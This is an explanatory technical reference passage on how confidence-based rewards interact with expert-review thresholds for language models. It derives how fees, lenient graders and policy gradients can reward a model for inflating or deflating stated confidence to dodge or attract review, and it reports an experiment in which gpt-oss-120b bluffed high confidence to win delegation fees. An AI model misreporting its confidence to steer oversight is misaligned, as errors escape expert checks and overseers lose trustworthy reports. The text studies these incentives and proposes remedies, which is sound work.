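Students also have imperfect access to their own certainty. Kumaran relates the findings about models to two accounts of human confidence. In first-order accounts, confidence is the strength of the evidence behind the choice. In second-order accounts, people construct confidence after choosing, using that evidence and other cues, such as how easily the answer came to mind. A student who has just reread a chapter may tick level 3 because the words feel familiar. The model's assessment after its answer resembles the second-order account, since it forms at a separate point and only partly overlaps with the answer's probability.

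People also use confidence to guide action. The human studies that Kumaran cites found that confidence predicts whether people later change their minds, and that people adjust how they balance speed and accuracy after a low-confidence choice. But those studies typically did not test whether confidence predicts what people do better than it predicts whether they are right. Students might show the same gap as models, so it is not yet evidence that the two differ.

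The clearer difference is in the exam. When a student ticks level 3, they put six marks at risk, so stating their confidence and acting on it are one decision. In most experiments on models, the model risks nothing by stating a number and decides whether to commit in a separate prompt, so its stated confidence and its decision can differ. UCL's students also had long practice with feedback before the exam. A fair comparison would be with models trained on a confidence-based reward, not with models asked for a percentage without such training. On familiar kinds of question, Guo and colleagues' trained model was well calibrated, as the students were on average.

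### Reports on unfamiliar questions

Training on one kind of question can improve reports on another, but usually by less. After Xi and colleagues trained a model to state the probe's scores for trivia questions, its calibration error was 0.024 on new trivia questions and 0.113 on the other factual sets, where the original model's error was 0.542. Cacioli's rescued model had discrimination of 0.77 on trivia but 0.62 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

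The ranking of answers seems to carry over to a new subject better than the numbers do. When Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to mathematics problems, it still ranked the answers, but its scores were no longer accurate as probabilities. If a model's reports behave the same way, a review threshold chosen for trivia could send far too many or too few mathematics answers to an expert. A developer could correct the numbers by checking a sample of answers from the new subject, much as a teacher could relabel Cleo's inflated reports.

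Such a correction cannot help when the model holds a firm misconception. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its token probabilities and the agreement between its samples may be as high as they are for a fact it has learned correctly, so the correction would treat the two alike. A confidence report that matches those signals is honest in the second sense, and also in the third if the model stands by the answer. Telling the misconception from the fact takes evidence the model does not have, such as a source document or an expert's judgement.

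## What does an honest report earn when low confidence brings a review?

In an exam, the examiner marks every answer against the same key, whatever certainty the student stated, and a student who ticks level 1 gets no help from a tutor. When a model reports confidence below a review threshold, τ, an expert checks its answer. A proper scoring rule gives an honest report the highest expected score, but if the review also raises or lowers the model's reward, a dishonest report can earn more in total.

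The calculations in this section are this reference's own, except where they are credited to a source. They assume that the grader scores the answer as it stood before the review, so an expert's correction neither adds marks nor removes them. (Reviews that change the outcome being scored are a harder case.)

### A fee for each review

Under the reward that Damani and colleagues used, correctness minus the Brier score, a report q earns p² − (q − p)² on average, so an honest report (q = p) earns p². If the developer also subtracts a penalty k whenever q is below τ, an honest report earns only p² − k when p is below τ. Among the reports that avoid the penalty, exactly τ then earns the most, p² − (τ − p)². This is more than honesty earns whenever (τ − p)² is less than k, so the model does better by reporting τ for every p between τ − √k and τ.

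With τ = 0.7 and k = 0.1, this band runs from 0.38 to 0.7.

| Chance of being correct (p) | Honest report earns | Reporting 0.7 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.69 | 0.376 | 0.476 |

Misreporting is most beneficial when confidence is just below the threshold, because a tiny exaggeration avoids the whole fee. At a confidence of 0.3, the exaggeration would have to be so large that the added Brier penalty would exceed the fee.

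Even small fees are harmful because the width of the band is proportional to the square root of the fee. A fee of 0.01, a hundredth of what a right answer earns, produces a band 0.1 wide. Cutting the fee by 90% narrows the band by only 68%.

A fee that matched the real cost of a review would be large, and it would charge the model for the expert's time without crediting it for the errors the expert catches. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the best threshold from the cost of the expert's labour and the cost of an uncaught error. With calibrated confidence, the cheapest policy is to escalate whenever p is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost, so a threshold of 0.7 is right when a review costs 30% as much as an error. If the developer values an error at the one point that a right answer earns, the matching fee is 0.3, and the band stretches from 0.15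 to 0.7.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs whose chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that 500 are wrong, and an expert spots every error in the outputs sent for review. With honest reports and τ = 0.7, the expert reads 700 outputs and catches 455 errors. If the model has learned, under a fee of 0.1, to report the confidence that earns the most reward, the expert reads 384 outputs and catches 310 errors. The workload falls by nearly half, but 145 more errors reach users.

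A bonus for review has the opposite effect. If a review adds b to the reward, the model earns the most by reporting just under τ when p is between τ and τ + √b. With b = 0.04, an answer with p = 0.8 earns 0.64 if the model reports honestly and about 0.67 if it reports slightly less than 0.7. In the batch of 1,000, the expert would read 200 more outputs and find 40 more errors.

### How a review cost reaches the weights

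Students may dislike a review because it takes time and can be embarrassing, which the marking scheme doesn't take into account. Suppose that ticking level 1 or 2 in Gardner-Medwin's scheme led to a visit from a tutor, and that a student would give up half a mark to avoid it. Level 3 is then better for the student than level 2 when 9p − 6 is more than 4p − 2.5, so the confidence needed to choose level 3 drops from 80% to 70%. A student who is 75% sure would tick level 3, losing a quarter of a mark on average to avoid the visit.

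A policy gradient has no equivalent of that private dislike. An expert's hour costs the hospital money, but the expense does not change the model's weights unless the developer includes it in the reward or lets reviews influence which outputs the model trains on next. In many systems, the developer does neither. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation system in which a second model estimates the chance that the language model is right, and a routing rule weighs the cost of a review against the cost of a mistake. Those costs enter only the routing rule, so they do not affect the language model's training.

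Stating a penalty in the prompt doesn't make it part of the reward either, and its effect on behaviour is erratic. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions, letting them either answer alone or give up points to use an expert's answer. At the highest penalty, a right answer from the expert scored −0.5 and a wrong answer given alone scored 0, so a student who only wanted marks would never have consulted the expert. The models still did so on 21% to 94% of trials. When the penalty for waiting rose from zero to 0.1 points, four of the models asked for help 12 to 14 percentage points *more* often.

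DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used training to make Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, respond more sensibly to the cost of errors. Telling the model that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating raised the share of decisions that suited those costs from 62.0% to only 63.9%, or to 78.8% when the model could also reason at length. They then fine-tuned it on worked examples that calculated the expected cost of acting. After that, it made the right decision on every dataset and at every cost ratio, apart from one borderline case. But the prompts supplied a figure for accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, and about 84% of its decisions were right.

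Some developers do include a penalty for human help in the reward. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained groups of language-model agents that could endorse another agent's solution, write a new one or defer to an expert. Deferring earned the score of the expert's answer minus a small penalty, which was larger than the penalty for writing a new solution. Unlike k above, this penalty came with credit for the expert's answer.

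*Res-HIL* (2026) penalises a robot for the moves just before a human takes over the controls, with the largest penalty on the last move. The penalty is small relative to the reward for success and applies to only a limited number of interventions per attempt. The robot doesn't report its confidence. A person watches it and decides when to step in, so the direct way for the robot to avoid the penalty is to act so that the person doesn't need to take over. A language model whose own confidence report triggers the review can avoid it more easily, by raising its stated confidence without changing its answer.

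The choice of training data can also teach a model to report high confidence, even when reviews carry no penalty. Suppose a developer sets aside every output that went to an expert and fine-tunes the model on the rest. In the batch of 1,000, the remaining 300 outputs all have reported confidence of 0.7 or more, so the model trains only on high numbers. Cacioli's filter accidentally had a similar effect when it removed nearly all the low targets from a training set. Yang and colleagues' method instead turns each expert demonstration into a training example.

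### When only reviewed answers get expert labels

Because expert labels are expensive, a developer who trains on outputs from real use might use them only where a review has already produced them and let an automatic grader score everything else. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models used as graders can occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct. If that happens often enough, a model earns more reward on average by avoiding review, even when k is zero.

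Suppose the automatic grader passes every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer with p = 0.6 then passes with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72. If the model reports 0.72, which is above the review threshold of 0.7, the automatic grader scores the answer and it earns 0.72² = 0.52 on average. If the model reports 0.6, an expert scores the answer and it earns 0.6² = 0.36 on average. Of the 0.16 difference, 0.12 comes from wrong answers that the grader passes and 0.04 from a smaller Brier penalty, because the grader's verdicts are more predictable than the expert's.

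This distortion affects much lower values of p than the review fee did. An answer with p = 0.1 earns 0.01 with an honest report, but 0.028 with a report of 0.7. Reporting at or above the threshold earns more than an honest report for every p above about 0.08, so nearly all the answers that most need expert review would avoid it. Reports already above the threshold also rise, from 0.8 to 0.86 for example.

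The usual calibration check would miss much of this. About 72% of the answers reported at 0.72 pass the automatic grader, so a developer who measured calibration with that grader would find the group well calibrated. The developer would need expert labels on unreviewed outputs to see the gap.

An overly strict grader pushes reports the other way. If it fails 30% of right answers and passes no wrong ones, an answer that is certain to be right earns at most 0.49 without review. The same answer reported at just under 0.7 goes to the expert and earns about 0.91, so every output would then be sent for review.

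### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Economists and computer scientists worked on this problem before anyone trained language models on confidence. In their version, a decision maker asks an expert for a forecast and acts on it. The expert can have a stake in the action, either because it may benefit or harm the expert directly or because it may determine which of the expert's forecasts can be scored.

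Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers forecasters who benefit directly from the decisions their forecasts inform. In one example, a mayor will rent a banquet hall for a ceremony if the chance of rain is above some threshold, and otherwise hold it in the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain when the true figure is just under the threshold, much as the review fee gives a reason to report 0.7.

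Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty best exactly when it equals a proper score minus what the forecaster gains from the decision. So a model that loses k when an expert steps in to review must get k back. If the decision maker misjudges the forecaster's stake by up to δ, then under a natural class of payments the forecaster's best report differs from its true belief by at most √(2δ/m), where m measures how sharply the expected score curves. Under correctness plus Brier, an honest report's expected score is p², so m is 2 and the limit is √δ. A developer who ignores a fee of k misjudges the stake by k, so the limit is √k, which is the width of the band above.

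Giving the Brier score more weight would sharpen the curve. With weight w the band narrows to √(k/w), so quadrupling the weight halves it. But the extra weight upsets the balance between accuracy and calibration. At w = 4, an honest answer with p = 0.7 earns 0.7 − 4 × 0.21 = −0.14, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on the question than by trying to answer it. A weight of 1 avoids this because an honest answer then earns p² on average, which always rises with p.

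Boutilier suggests punishing misreports heavily only near the threshold, since a misreport elsewhere doesn't change the decision. For example, every unreviewed output could earn an extra 0.3 if it is right and lose 0.7 if it is wrong. This adds p − 0.7 on average, which is zero at the threshold and negative below it. With k = 0.1, the band narrows from 0.32 to 0.09.

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) examines the limits of such payments. In its example, climate scientists may own land that a flood barrier would devalue, or have ties to the firm that would build it. When experts have a stake in a decision that responds at all to their reports, no finite payment budget can rule out manipulation. The unavoidable distortion grows in proportion to the stakes and to how sensitive the decision is to the reports, and it shrinks as the budget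 grows. The best payments concentrate on the region where the decision is most sensitive, which supports Boutilier's suggestion.

This impossibility matters mainly for stakes that nobody set on purpose. A developer who writes a fee into the reward knows its size and can cancel it exactly. But if users give lower ratings to answers delayed by a review, and those ratings feed into the reward, the model faces a fee of unknown size. If the developer's estimate of that fee is off by 0.01, a band 0.1 wide remains.

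Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalised the other kind of stake in 2010. Their expert doesn't care which action is taken, but is scored only on the forecast for the chosen action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) adapt one of Othman and Sandholm's examples in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. One action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the decision maker takes whichever has the better forecast. An honest expert gets the better action chosen and expects a score of −0.25 under the negative Brier score. An expert who forecasts 20% for the better action and an honest 25% for the worse one gets the worse one chosen and expects about −0.19, because its outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast isn't penalised because the better action is never taken.

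The lenient grader creates a milder form of this problem. Every output gets some score, but the report determines whether the lenient grader or the expert gives it, and nobody learns how the expert would have judged an unreviewed output.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found the condition under which honesty is strictly best for such an expert. The decision maker must give every action some chance of being chosen, even one that looks bad, and must divide the score by that chance. If an action is taken one time in twenty, its score is multiplied by twenty, so on average each forecast counts as much as if someone had tested it every time. Less randomness means bigger multipliers and a larger worst-case loss for the decision maker. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude any direct interest the expert has in which action is chosen, so their method solves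 the problem of missing labels but not the problem of fees.

Few decision makers like acting at random. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) names loans and construction projects as cases where having to do so is an obstacle, and offers a counterpoint to this requirement. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead uses forecasts of proxies that anyone can observe whatever the decision, so the decision needs no randomness. Reviews are an unusually easy case for random choice because a random review of a good answer wastes only a few minutes of an expert's time, whereas a random loan to a bad borrower may never be repaid.

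Boeken and colleagues prove more broadly that ordinary scoring rules, including the Brier score, can't guarantee correct forecasts when a forecast can influence the situation it will later face. This result doesn't apply when a grader scores the answer as it stood before review, because the review can't change whether that answer was right.

They also give a positive result that suits reviews. If experts receive the same payoff as the decision maker, they have no reason to steer the decision wrongly, and adding a small proper score rewards precise forecasts. For reviews, this means the score must include both of the decision maker's losses, through the existing fee of k for a review and a new charge of k/(1 − τ) for every wrong answer that escapes review. With k = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, the charge is one third of a point. When p = 0.6, an honest report still earns 0.26, but reporting 0.7 now earns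 0.35 − 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.22. At p = 0.7 the expected charge equals the fee, so moving the report across the threshold in either direction gains nothing.

### What the remedies cost in expert time

The simplest remedy is to leave the fee out, so that the reward is equal on both sides of τ. This takes no extra expert time, because the threshold already limits how many outputs the expert sees. The model still has an incentive to save reviews by answering better. Even without a fee, raising p from 0.65 to 0.75 lifts an answer over the threshold and adds 0.14 to the average reward. A developer who wants the fee in the reward for other reasons can add the charge for unreviewed errors, which restores honesty and needs no extra reviews.

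Both versions depend on accurate scoring of the unreviewed answers. This is easy during training on questions with an answer key and requires no expert. With outputs from real use, someone has to find out which unreviewed answers were wrong, so random review is worth the effort.

Suppose experts review every output with reported confidence below 0.7 and a random 5% of those above it. If the reports are honest, the random checks add 15 reviews to the 700 already required in the batch of 1,000. Following Chen and colleagues, the developer scores only the outputs that an expert has labelled and multiplies the rewards for those above the threshold by 20. Honest reporting is then the best strategy again, regardless of how the automatic grader would have scored the outputs.

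Random reviews make the reward noisier. For an answer with p = 0.9 and an honest report, the standard deviation of the reward rises from 0.54 to about 4.3. Estimating the average reward equally precisely takes about 63 times as many outputs, and about three times as many expert labels, as it would if experts labelled every output. The developer can reduce the noise by keeping the automatic grader's rewards and using the random reviews only to correct them. For a reviewed answer, the correction is 20 times the difference between the expert's reward and the grader's, so it is zero when they agree and large when the expert rejects an answer that the grader passed. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in a group, which would shrink these rare large corrections and could undo the remedy.

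Random review barely weakens the incentive that a fee creates to avoid review. Reporting 0.7 avoids a review 95% of the time instead of always, so the band narrows from √k to √(0.95k), or from 0.316 to 0.308. The incentive disappears completely only if the chance of review is the same at every level of confidence, but then reports can't direct the expert to the answers most likely to be wrong. Reviewing a random 70% of the batch takes 700 reviews, the same number as the threshold with honest reports, but catches 350 errors instead of 455.

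A gradual policy is a compromise. Let r(q) be the probability of review at a stated confidence of q, falling smoothly as q rises. The average reward is p² − (q − p)² − k r(q), and setting its slope to zero gives

q = p − k r′(q)/2.

The slope r′ is negative, so the report is too high, by an amount that depends on the fee and on how steeply the policy falls. Suppose r falls in a straight line from 1 at a confidence of 0.5 to 0 at 0.9. Its slope is −2.5, and with k = 0.1 the shift is 0.125. An answer with p = 0.6 gets a report of 0.725. The misreport gains only 0.016 over honesty, compared with 0.09 under the sharp threshold, so training has less reason to find it. Over most of this range the shift is constant, and anyone who knows it can subtract it. (Near the top the reports bunch together, and every p from 0.775 to 0.9 leads to a report of 0.9.)

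Boutilier suggests that a random policy of this kind could make honest forecasts optimal if the scoring rule curves sharply enough. But under a smooth rule like the Brier score, some shift always remains wherever r slopes, unless the developer also refunds the fee. Boutilier notes that concealing the decision rule weakens the incentive to misreport, since an expert who doesn't know where the threshold lies can't aim for it. Concealment alone won't work on a model in training, because its samples fall on both sides of a fixed threshold and earn different rewards. Drawing a new threshold for each output works to a degree. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of review at each confidence level is the same as under the gradual policy above.

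The table compares these policies on the batch of 1,000 outputs, assuming that the model has learned whichever reports earn the most.

| Policy | Expert reviews | Errors caught, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.7, equal reward on both sides | 700 | 455 |
| Threshold of 0.7, fee of 0.1 | 384 | 310 |
| The same fee, with 5% random review above the threshold | 422 | 324 |
| The same fee, with gradual review from 0.5 to 0.9 | 580 | 406 |
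| The same fee, with random review of 70% of all outputs | 700 | 350 |

Gradual review catches slightly fewer errors when reports are honest. With the same 700 reviews, it catches 448 errors instead of 455, because it reviews some answers with p = 0.8 and skips some with p = 0.6. But it helps protect against a hidden fee, so a developer who suspects one and can't measure it gives up little by using gradual review.

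A developer who does know the fee could instead leave it in place and raise the threshold. With k = 0.04 the band is 0.2 wide, so a threshold of 0.9 brings in the expert exactly when p is below 0.7. This uses no extra expert time, but every answer with p between 0.7 and 0.9 now carries the same report of 0.9, so users learn less from it. It also fails once k is above 0.09, because the threshold would have to be higher than 1.

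The last option is to stop using the report to choose what gets reviewed. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate program to estimate the chance that a response is right, and holds back responses that score too low. The program found errors with an average precision of 0.867, compared with 0.576 for the models' stated confidence. Expert time is still the main expense. In a helpdesk example, reviewers who started with the least certain responses had to examine 79% of all responses before the system reached 95% accuracy. The honest threshold in the imaginary batch reaches the same accuracy with 70% reviewed.

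You et al. also used a simple rule, instead of the models' own judgment, to choose between the same model and expert answers by expected score. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' choices. A version that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on individual questions did just as well, so most of the benefit came from applying the scoring consistently.

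If a separate estimator decides which answers are reviewed, a model can't avoid the penalty for a review by changing its stated confidence. But if the penalty stays in the reward, training will favour answers that the estimator scores highly, whether or not they are right.

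## Does training find the misreports that pay?

Training may never find a misreport, even one that scores higher than an honest report. Whether it does depends on how the training program assigns credit for what happens after a report. This matters most when an expert corrects the answers they review and the grader scores the corrected version, because the report then changes the outcome it is supposed to predict.

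Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right, the review threshold is 0.7, and 95% of answers are right after expert review. The table uses the reward from Damani and colleagues, which is correctness minus the Brier score.

| Report | Does the expert review the answer? | Chance that the scored answer is right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 95% | 0.78 |
| 0.69 | Yes | 95% | 0.83 |
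| 0.70 | No | 60% | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | No | 60% | 0.24 |

No report matches the chance that the final answer is right. Any report below 0.7 brings in the expert, which raises that chance to 0.95, so the report is too low. Any report of 0.7 or more keeps the expert away, which leaves the chance at 0.6, so the report is too high. The honest report in the usual sense, the chance that the model's own answer is right, is still 0.6, but a report just under 0.7 now earns the most, because it is the closest to 0.95 that the model can report and still get the expert's help.

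The same report also scores best for many answers that aren't doubtful. It scores about 0.84 for any p, while an honest report above the threshold scores p², so honesty scores higher only when p is above about 0.92. Among 1,000 answers with values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expert would receive about 917 instead of 700. Subtracting 0.35 from the reward for each review would bring the number back to 700, because the two reports would then score the same at p = 0.7. But the reviewed answers would still all have the same stated confidence, so the expert could not tell which of them needed the most attention.

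### Reports that come true and reports that score best

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this problem for any forecast that influences what it predicts. They write f(q) for the chance of the event once the forecaster has reported q. A report is a fixed point if f(q) = q, meaning that the reported chance is accurate once the report is made. A report is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score, taking into account its effect on the outcome. They use the fixed point as their standard of honesty because people can rely on such a report when making decisions.

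In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. With the response curve chosen for the example, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for a forecast of 60%. A forecaster choosing among the three only to improve its score would avoid 60%, but would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though a run is much more likely after a forecast of 90%.

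Expert review works in the opposite direction, since a higher report makes help less likely and so lowers f(q), the chance that the final answer is right. A falling curve crosses the line f(q) = q at most once, so a review policy never produces more than one self-fulfilling report. If f is continuous, there is always one, but a sharp review threshold makes f jump, so there may be none.

Even when a fixed point exists, it usually isn't the report that scores best. The expected Brier penalty is now (q − f)² + f(1 − f), and the report also affects the second term, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Moving slightly away from the fixed point adds only a tiny squared error but changes the outcome's predictability in proportion to the move, so a small misreport in the right direction lowers the expected penalty.

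Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the size of the error at any best report between 0 and 1:

q − f(q) = f′(q) × (q − ½).

If changing the report changes the outcome's probability by at most L times as much, the error is at most L/2. A forecaster with a modest influence, L = 0.2, could be off by up to 0.1. Adding a point for correctness changes the equation to q − f(q) = f′(q) × q, so the error can be as large as L. The limit doubles because the model now gains from making the answer right as well as from making it predictable.

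Oesterheld and colleagues prove such bounds for proper scoring rules in general and show that, under fairly mild assumptions, a fixed point is almost never the best-scoring report. In simulations with the Brier score and two outcomes, the worst errors reached the bound for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated response curves, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10.

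They also looked for better scoring rules. With only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, a developer who knows L can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the penalty for a misreport then depends heavily on where it falls on the scale. For L = 0.5 and an allowed error of 0.01, the rule in their proof penalises a misreport near two thirds about 360 times as heavily as one of the same size near one half. A model trained on it might learn little about reporting probabilities near one half. No such rule helps at a sharp threshold, where L has no upper limit.

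### How the training program gives credit

The learning procedure determines which of the two kinds of report a model ends up giving. An Alignment Forum post by Treutlein and Hudson, which became an appendix to the same paper, compares procedures that treat the outcome as fixed with procedures that credit a report for its effect on the outcome.

In the simplest procedure, refitting, the developer measures how often the answers were right, trains the model to report that figure, and repeats. In the opening example, the expert steps in when the model reports 0.6, and 95% of the answers are right. The next report is therefore 0.95, so the expert stays away and accuracy drops to 60%. The reports alternate between 0.6 and 0.95 forever, and each is off by 0.35. Cacioli's method of fine-tuning a model on its measured success rates would produce the same cycle if a developer repeated it on answers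 that experts had corrected.

Another procedure takes a small gradient step after each outcome. It treats the recorded outcome as fixed and calculates only how a different report would have scored against it, ignoring the report's effect on the world. Researchers call this a stop-gradient. In the example, the report rises when it is below 0.7 and falls when it is above, so it hovers around that threshold. The upward steps are two and a half times as large as the downward ones (0.25 against 0.10), so the report spends two sevenths of its time just below 0.7 and five sevenths just above. Overall, 70% of the scored answers are right, so the reports are calibrated on average, although each individual report is miscalibrated.

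*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a model as stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, and extends the definition to mixtures of models. Under this definition, the opening example has no stable single report, but a mixture of reports on either side of 0.7 is very nearly stable.

A policy gradient also counts the score gained from the expert's corrections as part of a report's reward, so it reinforces a report of 0.69 more than one of 0.95. Treutlein and Hudson note that policy gradients would therefore optimise for the best-scoring report, and so would a method that learns to estimate the score of each possible report and chooses the highest.

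The next table compares the procedures under the sharp threshold and under a gradual policy, in which the chance of review falls linearly from 1 at a confidence of 0.5 to 0 at 0.9.

| Procedure | Sharp threshold at 0.7 | Gradual review from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting to measured accuracy | Swings between 0.60 and 0.95 | Settles at 0.74 |
| Small gradient steps on recorded outcomes | Hovers around 0.70; expert sees 2 answers in 7 | Settles at 0.74; expert sees 40% |
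| Policy gradient on the whole reward | Just under 0.70; expert sees every answer | About 0.50; expert sees 99% |

Gradual review makes f continuous, so a consistent report exists. That report is 0.74, because the expert reviews 40% of answers given with that confidence, which raises their accuracy from 60% to 74%. Refitting reaches this report only if the slope of f is between −1 and 1. Since a review adds 0.35 to accuracy, the decline in review must be spread over a range of reports wider than 0.35. When f is decreasing, small enough gradient steps reach the consistent report without this condition. A policy gradient moves away from it under either policy, because reporting 0.74 gets an average reward of only 0.55, compared with 0.70 for reporting 0.50.

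This is a problem for confidence-based rewards because developers usually train stated confidence with policy gradients. A method like ConfTuner, which applies its score directly to the model's probabilities for each confidence value, treats the recorded result as fixed and should move towards consistent reports instead. But a developer can reintroduce the problem by accident. Treutlein and Hudson warn that choosing the training settings with the highest total score would favour methods that influence outcomes, even if each run uses a stop-gradient.

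They also mention decoupled approval, a technique that samples the action a model takes separately from the action that receives feedback. Applied to reviews, the model would state its confidence in an answer twice. One statement would determine whether the expert stepped in, and the training program would score and reinforce only the other. Training could then not reinforce a statement for bringing in the expert.

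Here too, training can find the better-rewarded misreport only if the model sometimes produces it. Suppose again that a model can report only 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and reports 0.9 nine times in ten, but now p = 0.6 and review corrects wrong answers. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.70 on average, against 0.35 for 0.7 and 0.27 for 0.9. The initial gradient on the logit for 0.5 is 0.020, about ten times the gradient towards honesty for the similarly overconfident model without review. A threshold creates a large difference in reward between neighbouring reports, which is much easier to learn than the small differences under the Brier score.

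### Audits and competing forecasters

Audits don't always remove a forecaster's incentive to misreport. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of forecasts that influence events. In one version, the true probability moves from p towards the forecast q, becoming αq + (1 − α)p, as when a forecast of high inflation leads people to buy early. The forecaster also expects an audit penalty that grows with the gap between q and p. However large this penalty is, an honest forecast isn't the best one under any strictly proper scoring rule unless p is 0, ½ or 1.

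For the Brier score, Chan solves for the best forecast when the audit cost is high enough for a single peak to exist. Writing the expected audit cost as (a/2)(q − p)², it is

q = p + α(2p − 1)/(a + 2 − 4α),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With α = 0.25 and p = 0.8, a forecaster who faces no audits reports 0.95. At a = 2 the report falls to 0.85, and at a = 9 to 0.815. Heavier audits shrink the misreport but never remove it, for the same reason that the Brier score tolerates small errors. The audit cost is flat around the honest report, while the gain from influencing the event is not.

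Chan proposes paying the forecaster a constant amount, so that only the audit cost depends on the report and the forecaster does best by being honest. Chan doubts that this carries over to algorithms, because it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on them. In training, subtracting a penalty from the reward is easy, but measuring p is hard. An auditor who sees one wrong answer can't tell whether a report of 0.8 was exaggerated. The developer could have the model answer each question many times and compare its report with the share of its answers that were right before any review. That would remove the expert's influence from the score.

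In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) instead asks the forecaster for a separate prediction for each action the decision maker might take. In the opening example, the model could report 0.6 without a review and 0.95 with one, and both could be true at once. The forecaster still has a reason to steer the decision towards whichever action has the more predictable outcome, as in Othman and Sandholm's example. Hudson removes this incentive by using two or more forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the decision towards an easy prediction, the others gain just as much from it.

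Hudson tested this on simulated decisions with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured the actions with the best predicted results. Hudson then trained other networks to predict the outcomes, and deliberately let the gradient include each prediction's effect on the decision.

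Without the competitive score, the networks became most accurate about the actions that the decision maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at that point the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the competitive score, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two differing predictions from the same network removed the steering faster and more completely than cutting the gradient through the decision.

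The experiment shows that training produces manipulative forecasts when it rewards them, and that the manipulation can get worse as training continues. When the network's prediction for an action is inaccurate, training rewards the network for keeping that action from being chosen, and then nothing corrects the prediction. Hudson built in this reward deliberately, but suggests several ways it could arise unintentionally. A model might search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, or competition might preserve the models that score best. A model trained only on historical data might also start to influence events once its predictions reach people who act on them.

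### A model that is paid when the user trusts it

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides evidence from a language model. In the game, a user has a series of tasks, each worth 1 when completed. The user can do a task themselves, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or delegate it to an AI agent for a fee of 0.10. The agent privately learns whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and reports one of those two figures. A user who knew the truth would delegate only the easy tasks, because delegating gains an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one, compared with 0.50 for doing the task themselves.

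The agent is either honest, and always reports the truth, or strategic, and reports whatever earns it the most fees. It gets its fee even if it fails, and no scoring rule rewards accuracy, so a strategic agent's only reason to report truthfully is its reputation. The user doesn't know the agent's type or ability, and sees how well it did only after delegating.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user expected honesty, they would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent could then bluff without harming its reputation. In equilibrium, the agent always claims high confidence if its reputation would survive a failure or if it cares enough about the current fee. Otherwise it bluffs only some of the time. Understating confidence can hide a likely failure, because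 the user never sees the result, but it benefits the agent only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

They then put gpt-oss-120b in the agent's role and told it the true chance of success, so that any false report would reflect the incentives and not a poor estimate. They varied the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the current round, and collected 3,999 valid reports. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. The model bluffed about 72% of the time where the theory predicts it would always bluff.

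The model seems to have bluffed too little because it misjudged the user. Before each report, it wrote down the payoff it expected from each choice. When the two payoffs differed, it picked the choice with the higher one 95% of the time. But its estimates implied a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, even when the user was certain to do so. It also treated failure as a risk to its reputation in cases where failure could not have damaged it.

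In a second experiment, the model answered real mathematics questions and could report any confidence from 0 to 1. It answered each of 478 questions both with a plain prompt and inside the game. Some questions were repeated, so there were 1,088 pairs of answers in total.

| | Plain prompt | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
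| Overconfidence (the gap between them) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

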